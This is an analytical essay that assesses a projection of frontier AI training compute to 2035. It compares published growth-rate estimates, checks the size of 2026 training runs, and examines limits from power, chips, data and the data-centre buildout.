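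Earlier estimates based on small samples had disagreed. Sevilla and colleagues recount that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of 11.5× a year, in fifteen systems from 2012 to 2018. Later growth was slower. Alex Lyzhov then found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and concluded that growth had stalled. Sevilla and colleagues attribute both results to small samples and to the assumption that large and ordinary models follow one trend. Growth looks very fast over a period that ends with AlphaGo Zero and very slow over one that starts with it.

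*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla, 2024) used a larger database that ran to May 2024. It found recent growth of 4× to 5× a year for all notable models, frontier models, the top language models, and the top models within leading companies. Epoch AI, which published the study, recommended that range as a baseline for future growth before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* page, last updated in September 2025, later put growth at 4.4× a year for notable models since 2010.

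Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, using the top-five rule. In a related analysis of training time, Epoch AI could estimate the training duration of 38 models selected by this rule, which gives a rough idea of the sample size. The choice of five seems to matter little. In a study of what drives the growth of training compute, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in slope between the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models, and similar results for start years from 2017 to 2019.

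Growth rates fitted to five OpenAI models ranged from 3× to 7× depending on where the fit began, so this stability is reassuring. It is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies, because all of Epoch AI's fits use the same database. If the database's estimates are systematically too low or too high for recent models whose developers disclose little, the fits will share that bias whichever rule is used to select models. Random errors in individual estimates matter less because they mostly add scatter around the fitted line.

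### What the choice does by 2035

Starting every fit from Sharma's anchor of 3×10^26 FLOP isolates the effect of the growth rate.

| Fit | Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 2035 run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | 12 chosen as representative | 2012–2026 | 3.51× | 2×10^31 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, main trend | 98 milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4× (Sharma uses 4.2×) | 2×10^32 (1×10^32 at 4.2×) |
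| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 16 far above the main trend | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 6×10^29 |
| Sevilla (2024) | four selection rules | 2010–May 2024 | 4–5× | 8×10^31 to 6×10^32 |
| Epoch AI, current | top five language models at release | since 2020 | 5× (4–6×) | 6×10^32 (8×10^31 to 3×10^33) |

Epoch AI's interval runs from 4× to 6× per year. Over the nine years to 2035, compute would grow by a factor of about 262,000 at the lower rate and about 10 million at the upper rate, a 38-fold difference. Sharma's Better rate of 4.2× is near the bottom of the interval, and the Current rate of 3.51× is below it.

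On this evidence, 5× a year is the best single estimate of how fast training compute for frontier language models has grown since 2020. It follows an explicit rule, and small changes to the rule change the result little. Sharma's 3.51× depends on twelve hand-picked models and doesn't fit well with the growth between its own end points. It isn't necessarily a worse guide to the next nine years, because growth could easily slow and the average up to 2035 may turn out to be close to 3.51×. That still wouldn't be evidence that Sharma's regression was sound.

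The range in the table also depends on the period each fit covers. A long period averages over more ups and downs, but it includes years when a university laboratory could train a frontier model. A short period is closer to current conditions but leaves fewer models to fit. Epoch AI's start in 2020 is a sensible compromise, since by then large companies were training language models on specialised clusters. However, the period still includes the years when those companies raised their budgets from a few million dollars to hundreds of millions.

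### How large were the runs of 2026?

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the anchor because OpenAI and its chip supplier disclosed some hardware details. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI called it the company's largest training run and said it had used more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas. The *New York Times* put the run at "nearly an octillion" calculations, or almost 10^27, in an October 2026 article, *What Are Data Centers Doing? A Mind-Boggling Amount of Math*. Parekh, who reports the number, says the article's figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates.

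The hardware formula provides a rough check. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive as saying that OpenAI used the company's Grace Blackwell systems. Sharma lists a peak of about 4×10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers for a Blackwell B200 chip and a power draw of about one kilowatt, which together give about 4×10^15 FLOP/s. That rating assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, which it cannot do in ordinary training, so a more realistic peak is 2×10^15 FLOP/s.

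At that speed, 100,000 chips could perform 2×10^20 operations per second. Infobae reports that training lasted 90 to 120 days, though it doesn't say where this comes from. That is 7.8 to 10.4 million seconds, enough for 1.6×10^27 to 2.1×10^27 operations at full speed. The result then depends on utilisation and on the number format:

| Assumption | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, one third of peak speed, as for GPT-4 | 5×10^26 to 7×10^26 |
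| 16-bit, half of peak speed | 8×10^26 to 1.0×10^27 |
| 8-bit at twice the peak rate, one third of peak speed | 1.0×10^27 to 1.4×10^27 |

So "nearly an octillion" is plausible, if a little high for a run entirely in 16-bit arithmetic. Transformer cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a 10^27 FLOP run would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. He was writing when the standard chip was NVIDIA's H100, which has about half the 16-bit speed of a Blackwell. His minimum is therefore equivalent to about 100,000 Blackwells, which again makes 10^27 possible, but with little margin. These comparisons are not fully independent of the *Times* figure, which may come from a very similar calculation. The least certain input is the length of the run, and the estimate is proportional to it.

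The lowest figure in the table is well above Sharma's anchor of 3×10^26 FLOP. Moving the anchor to 10^27 multiplies every later value by 3.3. At 3.51× a year, compute takes 0.96 years to grow by that factor, so the Current path reaches each compute level about a year earlier. Its 2035 endpoint rises from 2.4×10^31 to 8×10^31 FLOP.

An anchor also needs a date. Sharma gives only the year, and at 3.51× a year, compute grows about threefold between January and December. A model's release date can add ambiguity because the training run ended some time before it. An error of a few months is tolerable in a projection to a whole year nearly a decade away, but its effect can be as large as the disagreement over how big the run was.

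Sharma fitted the slope to models chosen as representative, whereas GPT-6 Astra may be the largest run of the year. The value of 3×10^26 may therefore be about right for a typical frontier run, and 10^27 is not necessarily the correct replacement.

A projection's starting point and growth rate should come from models selected by the same rule. A projection of the largest run of 2035 could start from 10^27 FLOP and use the growth rate of past records. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the record rose about 3,200-fold, or 3.6× a year. Continuing at that rate from 10^27 gives 1.1×10^32 FLOP in 2035, which is close to Sharma's Better endpoint despite the different starting point and growth rate. The record grew more slowly than Epoch AI's 5× a year partly because GPT-3 was so far ahead of other models in 2020. Measuring from a less exceptional model would give a higher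 rate, so the agreement with Sharma is partly a coincidence.

### How error grows with the horizon

Epoch AI's interval describes uncertainty about the past growth rate. A projection can also be wrong because future growth differs from past growth. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond derived a formula that accounts for both sources of error. They tested it on the falling costs of 53 technologies by choosing past dates, forecasting from the years just before each one and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

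Farmer and Lafond's basic model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the quantity changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the resulting level. In a regression, by contrast, an AI model above the trend line gives no reason to expect the next one to be above it too. The random walk suits training compute better in at least one respect, because a company that builds an unexpectedly large cluster still has it a year later.

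If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate as the years go by. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated growth rate. That rate is an average over m years, so its variance is σ²/m, and an error in it moves the forecast by the same amount in every future year. With τ years ahead, the resulting error is τ times as large and its variance τ² times as large.

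Sharma's projection runs nine years ahead from about fourteen years of data. The bracket is then 9 + 81/14, or about 14.8, with 9 coming from future shocks and 5.8 from error in the growth rate. More past data would reduce only the 5.8. The forecast's standard deviation is σ times the square root of 14.8, or about 3.8σ. For a forecast one year ahead, it would be only slightly more than σ.

The record training runs give a rough value for σ. GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was two and a half years older. GPT-4 used 67 times as much as GPT-3 after less than three years, Grok 4 used 24 times as much as GPT-4 after a little over two, and GPT-6 Astra used about twice as much as Grok 4 after fourteen months. Treating these as steps of a random walk gives a σ of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Four steps are too few for a precise estimate, and errors in the compute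 figures inflate σ, so the table also gives results for half that value.

| Years ahead | Typical error if σ = 0.2 | Typical error if σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 2.6 |
| 3 | factor of 2.4 | factor of 5.8 |
| 5 | factor of 3.3 | factor of 11 |
| 9 | factor of 5.9 | factor of 35 |

"Typical" here means one standard deviation. If the shocks follow a bell curve, about two thirds of outcomes should fall within this factor of the forecast. Around Sharma's Better endpoint of 10^32.1, the range for 2035 is 10^31.3 to 10^32.9 with the smaller σ and 10^30.5 to 10^33.6 with the larger. The Current endpoint of 10^31.4 lies inside both ranges, so fourteen years of history give little reason to treat Current and Better as distinct futures, even though Better ends five times higher.

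The Optimistic endpoint is 3.4 orders of magnitude above Better. If σ is 0.4, that gap is 2.2 standard deviations, so on statistical grounds alone the outcome would be rare but conceivable. If σ is 0.2, the gap is more than four standard deviations, and past variation offers practically no support for such an outcome. How plausible the endpoint looks therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody can estimate well from so few records.

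Farmer and Lafond's approach also changes the central projection. In a random walk with drift, the best estimate of average growth uses only the first and last observations, because the ones in between cancel out. For Sharma's sample, this estimate is the 4.75× a year between AlexNet and the 2026 runs, which gives an endpoint of about 10^32.6. Sharma's regression on the same sample gives 10^31.4, a fifteenth as much. A forecaster who distrusts the rough AlexNet estimate might reasonably prefer the regression, since the random-walk method relies entirely on the first and last values. But Sharma mixes the two methods by starting from the latest value, as in a random walk, and then adding a regression slope.

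The ranges above are probably still too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that unusually good years tended to follow one another in their data, as did bad ones. With the strength of correlation that best fit their data across technologies, the typical error at nine years is about a third larger in orders of magnitude. If σ is 0.4, the error grows from a factor of 35 to more than 100.

Training compute also differs from the technologies they studied. Their data are mostly unit costs, which fall as manufacturers learn to make a product more cheaply. Training compute depends both on cost and on how much a handful of companies choose to spend on one model, so a single board decision could halve or double it. The formula assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones and are as likely to push compute up as down. It does not account for known future limits, such as the point around 2027 when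 Epoch AI expects developers to have little to gain from making their training runs any longer.

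## Growth rates derived from what could be built

The other way to build a scenario starts from how much electricity and how many chips will exist in 2035, which a line fitted to past models ignores. A forecaster estimates how much power, hardware and training time one developer could have by some date, calculates the largest training run this would allow, and works out how fast compute would have to grow to reach it. In a 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI put the largest feasible run of 2030 at about 2×10^29 FLOP. Sharma cites planned construction to support growth of 10× a year, but doesn't derive that rate from it. Taken at face value, the same plans support about 3× to 6× a year.

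### From power and chips to a training run

The compute of a run follows from the electricity behind it:

C = P × η × T

P is the power in watts that the cluster draws, η is its energy efficiency and T is the length of the run in seconds. The hardware formula used earlier for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra gives the same quantity by multiplying the number of chips, peak speed, utilisation and time.

Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 72 days. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 38% utilisation, the run used 3.8×10^25 FLOP. The cluster consumed 1.7×10^14 joules over the 72 days, so its efficiency was about 2×10^11 FLOP per joule.

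A feasibility study needs both formulas because a developer can run out of electricity while chips are plentiful, or the reverse. The growth rate comes last. If a run of size C_start today and one of size C_target are n years apart, then

g = (C_target / C_start)^(1/n)

A rate obtained this way is only the fastest growth that the estimated supply would permit. Developers may well choose to grow more slowly.

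### Four constraints on a run in 2030

Epoch AI tested whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year, its estimate of the trend at the time, until 2030. That would mean a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1.

The study projected that chips would become four times as efficient by 2030, that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power such a run needs by a factor of 24, from 5,000 times that of Llama's cluster to about 200 times, or 6 gigawatts.

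To see whether 6 gigawatts would be available, the study started from the roughly 40 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States. Growth of 15% a year, in line with utilities' and analysts' forecasts, would raise that to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Websites, cloud storage and other ordinary uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might hold a third of this and devote 80% of its share to one run, or 8 gigawatts. Allowing for uncertainty in each step gave a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts.

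No single campus was likely to have that much, so the calculation assumes that developers can spread a run over several states. Each data centre processes a separate portion of the data, and the centres then exchange their adjustments to the model. Signal travel adds only 0.11 seconds to each exchange, even around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. The exchanges need a lot of bandwidth, but the study found that the extra fibre would be cheap compared with a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

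For chips, the tightest constraints were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. Manufacturers were expanding both by 30% to 100% a year. The study's median estimate, which excludes chips that rival companies would own and those used to serve users, was that one run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, which would allow 9×10^29 FLOP.

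Data matters because larger models need more text to learn from. The study used a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, under which a developer trains on 20 tokens for every parameter. Combined with the 6ND formula, this gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

so compute rises with the square of the data. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for roughly 8×10^28 FLOP. Images, video and repeated passes over the same material extend the supply, by an amount nobody knows well. A fifty-fold range in usable tokens becomes a range of about 3,000-fold in compute.

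The last constraint is latency, the delay before each step of the calculation can begin. Data passes through a model's layers in order, and each batch of data has to wait for the previous one to update the model. The minimum length of a training run is therefore the delay per layer multiplied by the number of layers and the number of batches. Adding chips doesn't shorten this minimum. Larger batches shorten it, but beyond a certain size the model learns little from the extra data in each batch.

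| Constraint | Supply in 2030 (80% interval) | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | delays of current networks | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

A run has to satisfy all the constraints at once, so the tightest one sets its size. Epoch AI gave each input a probability distribution and linked inputs that tend to move together, since if power stations are built quickly, chip factories probably are too. The combined result was about 2×10^29 FLOP. Power was most likely to be the tightest constraint, followed by chips.

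That result is exactly where growth of 4× a year would have led, but it confirms the trend less than it appears to, because the true limit could easily be several times higher or lower. The power estimate also relies largely on forecasts of data centres' electricity demand, which may understate what suppliers could deliver if someone paid for more. The study acknowledged that its figure was arguably conservative for this reason. It also left out model-generated data, which could loosen the data constraint considerably.

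Reaching 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030 requires growth of 5.1× a year from Sharma's 2026 anchor of 3×10^26, or 3.8× a year from 10^27, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The Current and Better paths both stay below 2×10^29 in 2030. The Optimistic path reaches 3×10^30, 15 times that level and above the whole range for power.

### What the buildout looks like in late 2026

Power for AI has grown faster than the study assumed. The study expected American AI data centres to have around 30 gigawatts by 2030, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts their needs at 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. An OpenAI memo, described in Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, said the company had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and plans to have 30 by 2030, as much as the study allotted to all AI developers in the country combined. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts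 in 2025, with plans for 7 to 8 by the end of 2027.

Those company plans imply growth of 1.7× a year for OpenAI and 2.2× to 2.4× for Anthropic, which is slower than the headline figures might suggest. The largest single sites are growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3× a year, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or 3.3× a year. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

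SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the biggest site in operation, with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. The largest on its list for 2030 is OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico, at 5.1 million. If OpenAI used that whole site for one nine-month run, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, it would get about 10^29 FLOP, half of the study's 2×10^29. A run of the study's size would therefore probably need two or more such sites, as the study had assumed. There is still time for someone to announce a larger site, and Epoch AI expects Stargate New Mexico to reach 5.1 million H100 equivalents as early as the end of 2028, according to its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

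Money hasn't been an obvious obstacle so far. Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. But it found that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, so further growth will depend more on borrowing.

Politics may be a tighter constraint than the study assumed. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 on a campaign that backed curbs on data centre construction, and that voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. In Utah, opposition and lawsuits have delayed Stratos, a proposed 9-gigawatt campus that Kiplinger says would use more electricity than the rest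 of the state.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

The easiest way to get more compute from a given cluster is to train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. But a developer who starts a long run is committed to the algorithms and chips available at the start. A rival who starts later with better methods can train for less time and finish on the same day with a better model.

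A short calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose the finishing date is fixed and the run lasts T years. If progress in algorithms and hardware raises the value of each day's training at a continuous rate r, then starting T years before the finish costs a factor of e^(−rT). The value of the run is proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

which is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3× a year and the improvement in computing per dollar at 1.35×. That makes r equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and T equal to 0.71 years, which is 8.6 months. The published interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because nobody knows the pace of algorithmic progress very precisely. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the best length would fall to under six months.

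If the trend since 2020 continued, frontier training runs would reach the limit in about May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. GPT-6 Astra's training run reportedly lasted 90 to 120 days, which suggests that at least one of the largest developers is still some way below the limit. The limit isn't absolute, because a developer can add new chips during a run.

Longer training runs contribute a factor of 1.4 to annual compute growth. Once runs stop lengthening, growth of 5× a year would slow to about 3.6× unless developers made up the difference with more chips. The record for computing capacity at a single site is growing 3.3× a year, which suggests a similar rate.

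### Stargate and Terafab

Sharma chose the 10× rate as a round number, rather than deriving it from data, and checked whether the construction plans for two projects could support it. Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, had a target of 10 gigawatts by 2029. Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies are building, is meant to produce a terawatt of AI hardware a year. Sharma judges that these projects make growth of 10× a year "technically conceivable on the capacity side".

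Plans like these pass through several stages, and some projects drop out along the way. A project may be technically possible without anyone proposing it, a company may announce one without the money to build it, and a fully financed site can still wait years for electricity. Tangermann cites reporting that roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States face delays or cancellation.

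OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture with Oracle and SoftBank. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April 2026, OpenAI said it had already passed its 10-gigawatt goal, three years early. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear that this figure refers to signed contracts, and adds that Stargate has become a catch-all brand for OpenAI's data centre plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that 2 of the 10 gigawatts come from Amazon. Who owns the building makes no difference to a training run, but anyone adding up the industry's plans could easily count those 2 gigawatts twice, under both OpenAI and Amazon.

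At the first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, only two of eight buildings were operating in March 2026. The rest were due by the middle of the year, which would bring the total to about 1.2 gigawatts. OpenAI and Oracle had just dropped a plan to add another 600 megawatts there. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes failed financing talks and says that electricity for the extension was about a year away, by which time the chips planned for it would have been a generation old. OpenAI also paused a project in Britain and abandoned one in Norway, according to The Decoder.

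Construction is under way at other sites, in New Mexico and in Shackelford County, Texas, where the state has just approved a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant for the campus (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). But Thomas also notes that the governor-elect of Texas campaigned on pausing all data centre permits. In August OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, and NVIDIA is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that the first 800 megawatts should start up in 2028 and construction will continue until 2032. Very little of this campus will therefore be available by 2029.

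Spending also shows the distance between contracts and capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings and equipment for Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts cost $32 billion, so 10 gigawatts at the same price would cost about $270 billion. In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion from Amazon, NVIDIA and SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026), which would pay for about 4 gigawatts if OpenAI spent it on nothing else. In practice, OpenAI's partners borrow to build most of the sites and OpenAI pays them over time, which works as long as its revenue keeps growing.

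Sharma described Terafab as not yet at the groundbreaking stage. Work on a $16.8 billion first phase has since begun, in October 2026 in Grimes County, Texas, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). According to planning documents, the total would be $55 billion initially and up to $119 billion with later extensions.

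| Stage | Stargate | Terafab |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 10 GW by 2029; OpenAI as a whole plans 30 GW by 2030 | chips drawing 1 TW, produced every year, with no date |
| Contracted or funded | contracts for 10 GW | first phase of $16.8 billion |
| Under construction | New Mexico, Shackelford County and others | first phase, since October 2026 |
| Operating | two buildings at Abilene in March 2026, with six more due by mid-year | nothing yet |

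Unlike Stargate's 10 gigawatts, the terawatt measures how much power one year's output of chips would draw, so it depends on someone finding that power. The United States generates about half a terawatt on average. Musk acknowledged the problem when he announced the project, and wrote that most of the chips would have to go into space, on solar-powered satellites. For use on Earth, he projected 100 to 200 gigawatts of chips a year, compared with his estimate of 20 gigawatts for current world output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*.

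Even the announced factory looks too small for a terawatt. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk is bringing in Tesla, SpaceX, xAI together* (2026) describes a plan for 100,000 wafers a month at first and a million later. One wafer yields about 28 processors the size of an H100, so a million wafers a month would make 336 million processors a year. At 700 watts each, they would draw 235 gigawatts, or about 570 with servers and cooling. Chips that run at higher power would raise the total, but the factory is also meant to make memory, which would use some of the wafers. Many of the processors would also go into cars and robots rather than frontier training.

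### Can these plans support 10× a year?

The best case for Sharma's rate comes from taking Stargate's target literally. Suppose OpenAI had 10 gigawatts in 2029 and used all of it for a single nine-month run, at Sharma's efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule. Nine months is 2.4×10^7 seconds, so

10^10 × 10^12 × 2.4×10^7 = 2.4×10^29 FLOP

The Optimistic path reaches 3×10^29 in 2029. That is remarkably close, and it may be why the rate looks conceivable.

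However, the agreement comes from comparing what 10 gigawatts could do in 2029 under favourable assumptions with the 2026 anchor of 3×10^26 FLOP, which is an estimate of what developers actually did. A fair comparison applies the same formula to both years. Two of Abilene's eight buildings would draw about 0.3 gigawatts, a reasonable guess for the power used by the 100,000 or more chips behind GPT-6 Astra. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, 0.3 gigawatts for three and a half months would give 2.7×10^27 FLOP, nine times Sharma's anchor. Growth from there to the 2029 figure of 2.4×10^29 FLOP would be only 4.5× a year.

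Most of the growth comes from power, which rises from 0.3 to 10 gigawatts in three years, or 3.2× a year. Lengthening runs from three and a half months to nine contributes up to 1.4× a year. The calculation above held efficiency constant, but on recent trends efficiency gains would add another 1.3× to 1.4× a year.

| Plan | Growth in power | Growth in efficiency | Growth in run length | Growth in compute |
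|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 GW in 2026 to 10 GW in 2029 | 3.2× | 1.3–1.4× | 1–1.4× | about 4–6× a year |
| 0.3 GW in 2026 to 1 TW in 2035 | 2.5× | 1.3–1.4× | 1–1.1× | about 3–4× a year |

The 0.3 gigawatts is the least certain number here. If the 2026 run drew only half as much, power would have to grow 4.1× a year to reach 10 gigawatts, and the upper end of the first row would rise to almost 8×. But the table also assumes that OpenAI would stop serving its users for nine months and use every chip it has for the run. Training GPT-6 Astra used at most a sixth of the company's computing power, judging by the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2025. The same share of 10 gigawatts would give a run of about 4×10^28 FLOP in 2029, well below the Optimistic path and close to the Better one.

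After 2029 the 10× path far exceeds the plans. At fixed efficiency, a nine-month run on that path would need 127 gigawatts in 2030, four times what OpenAI hopes to have by then, and 1.3 terawatts in 2031. Efficiency gains of 1.4× a year would delay the need for a full terawatt by less than a year.

Terafab is supposed to supply the later growth. If one developer could power a full terawatt of chips for a single nine-month run in 2035, at 10^12 FLOP per joule, the run would use 2.4×10^31 FLOP. This is the endpoint of Sharma's Current scenario, the lowest of the three. At Abilene's price, the hardware and buildings would cost about $27 trillion, nearly half of what the world's workers earn in a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Musk expects to use only 200 gigawatts a year on Earth, and a run limited to that would be a fifth as large.

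Higher efficiency would help, but it would still leave compute far below the Optimistic endpoint. Growth of 3× to 4× a year from GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP would give 2×10^31 to 3×10^32 FLOP in 2035, and the Optimistic endpoint is more than a thousand times higher than the top of that range. The two projects are decent evidence that growth could continue at the Current rate of 3.51× for some years, and with generous assumptions they might support the Better rate of 4.2×.

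## Splitting compute growth into energy and efficiency

A training run can grow only by using more energy or by getting more computation out of each joule. Sharma first calculates how much energy the three scenarios would need if efficiency stayed fixed, then asks how much of the growth could come from better hardware instead. At fixed efficiency, even the slowest scenario ends with a run that uses fourteen times as much electricity as all the world's data centres used in 2025. If efficiency keeps improving at its recent pace, that run would still use about as much as they did.

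### The identity

If E is the energy a run consumes in joules and η is the number of useful operations per joule, then

C = E × η

This is the earlier formula C = P × η × T with power and duration combined, because energy is power multiplied by time. Dividing the 2035 run by the 2026 run gives

C(2035) / C(2026) = [E(2035) / E(2026)] × [η(2035) / η(2026)]

The annual growth factors multiply in the same way. Compute growth of 3.51× a year could come from energy growing 2.62× and efficiency 1.34×, or from any other pair with the same product. On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions add. Compute grows by 4.9 orders of magnitude over nine years in the Current scenario, 5.6 in Better and 9 in Optimistic, and any growth that doesn't come from efficiency has to come from energy.

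*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lets us split past compute growth into energy and efficiency. Between 2019 and 2025, the power needs of the ten leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, their computation per joule rose 1.34× a year, and the largest training runs became 1.4× longer each year. Multiplying these factors gives 3.75× a year, a little less than the 4.2× growth in training compute over a similar period. Lower-precision arithmetic probably explains much of the difference. If each chip is rated at its fastest common number format, the performance of the leading company-owned machines grew 3.0× a year, and multiplying this by the 1.4× growth in run length gives 4.2×.

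The energy used by a frontier training run grew about 2.8× a year, which accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. More efficient hardware accounts for about 20%.

Energy analysts use the same identity in reverse. Thomas Spencer of the IEA showed it on a conference slide as "activity × intensity = energy consumption", where intensity is the energy needed per unit of activity, or 1/η for computing. According to IO+'s *the energy industry needs to understand more about compute*, the formula works well for steel but much less well for computing, because nobody knows how much computation society will want or how efficient chips will become. The two factors also affect each other, because cheaper computation encourages people to use more of it. A chip that halves the energy per operation may therefore not reduce electricity use.

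### Energy needs at fixed efficiency

In the Current scenario, the 2035 run takes 2.43×10^31 FLOP. With η fixed at 10^12 FLOP per joule, that requires 2.43×10^19 joules, or about 6,700 terawatt-hours (TWh) at 3.6×10^15 joules per TWh.

| Scenario | 2035 run (FLOP) | Energy (joules) | Energy (TWh) | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.4×10^31 | 2.4×10^19 | 6,700 | 14 times what all data centres used in 2025 |
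| Better | 1.2×10^32 | 1.2×10^20 | 34,000 | all the electricity the world generated in 2025 |
| Optimistic | 3×10^35 | 3×10^23 | 83 million | 480 years of world primary energy |

The world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). One Current run would take about a fifth of that, and one Better run slightly more than all of it. Primary energy also includes the fuel burned in cars, furnaces and boilers, and Sharma puts the world's use at 620×10^18 joules a year. An Optimistic run spread over nine months would draw 1.3×10^16 watts, more than the 10^16 watts that Sharma assigns to a civilisation that can use all the energy of a planet.

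By the same method, the 2026 run needs 83 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A 1.2-gigawatt data centre running all year could supply about 126 such runs. Sharma writes that the data centre uses ten times as much energy as a hundred of these runs, which appears to be a slip. On the Current path, 2033 is when a single run would first use more electricity than all data centres used in 2025. At about the same time, a run on the Optimistic path would start to need more energy than the world's primary energy use for a full year.

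### What the IEA expects data centres to use

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, rounds this up to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The central case in the IEA's 2025 study projects about 1,200 TWh in 2035. A "Lift-Off" case with faster AI adoption exceeds 1,700 TWh, according to DailyAI's *Power-hungry AI will devour Japan-sized energy supply by 2030* (2025).

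Even the Lift-Off total is only a quarter of what a single Current run would need at fixed efficiency, and it has to cover everything else data centres do.

These projections could well be too low. The IEA says demand could be higher after 2030, once manufacturers have had time to relieve shortages of chips and power equipment, and it reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. Asianet Newsable reports that the agency also tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres, whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. They should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete. Running at that capacity for a year, all 93 would use 438 TWh, a fifteenth of the energy a Current run would need at fixed efficiency.

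Sharma describes the assumed 100- to 1,000-fold growth in energy per run as consistent with the IEA's central case. In that projection, total data-centre electricity use grows only about threefold between 2024 and 2035, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from one run taking a larger share. There is room for this, since Sharma's 2026 run uses less than 0.02% of data-centre electricity. A run using a thousand times as much energy would need 83 TWh, or 7% of the IEA's central projection for 2035, and would require 13 gigawatts for nine months. OpenAI alone hopes to have 30 gigawatts by 2030.

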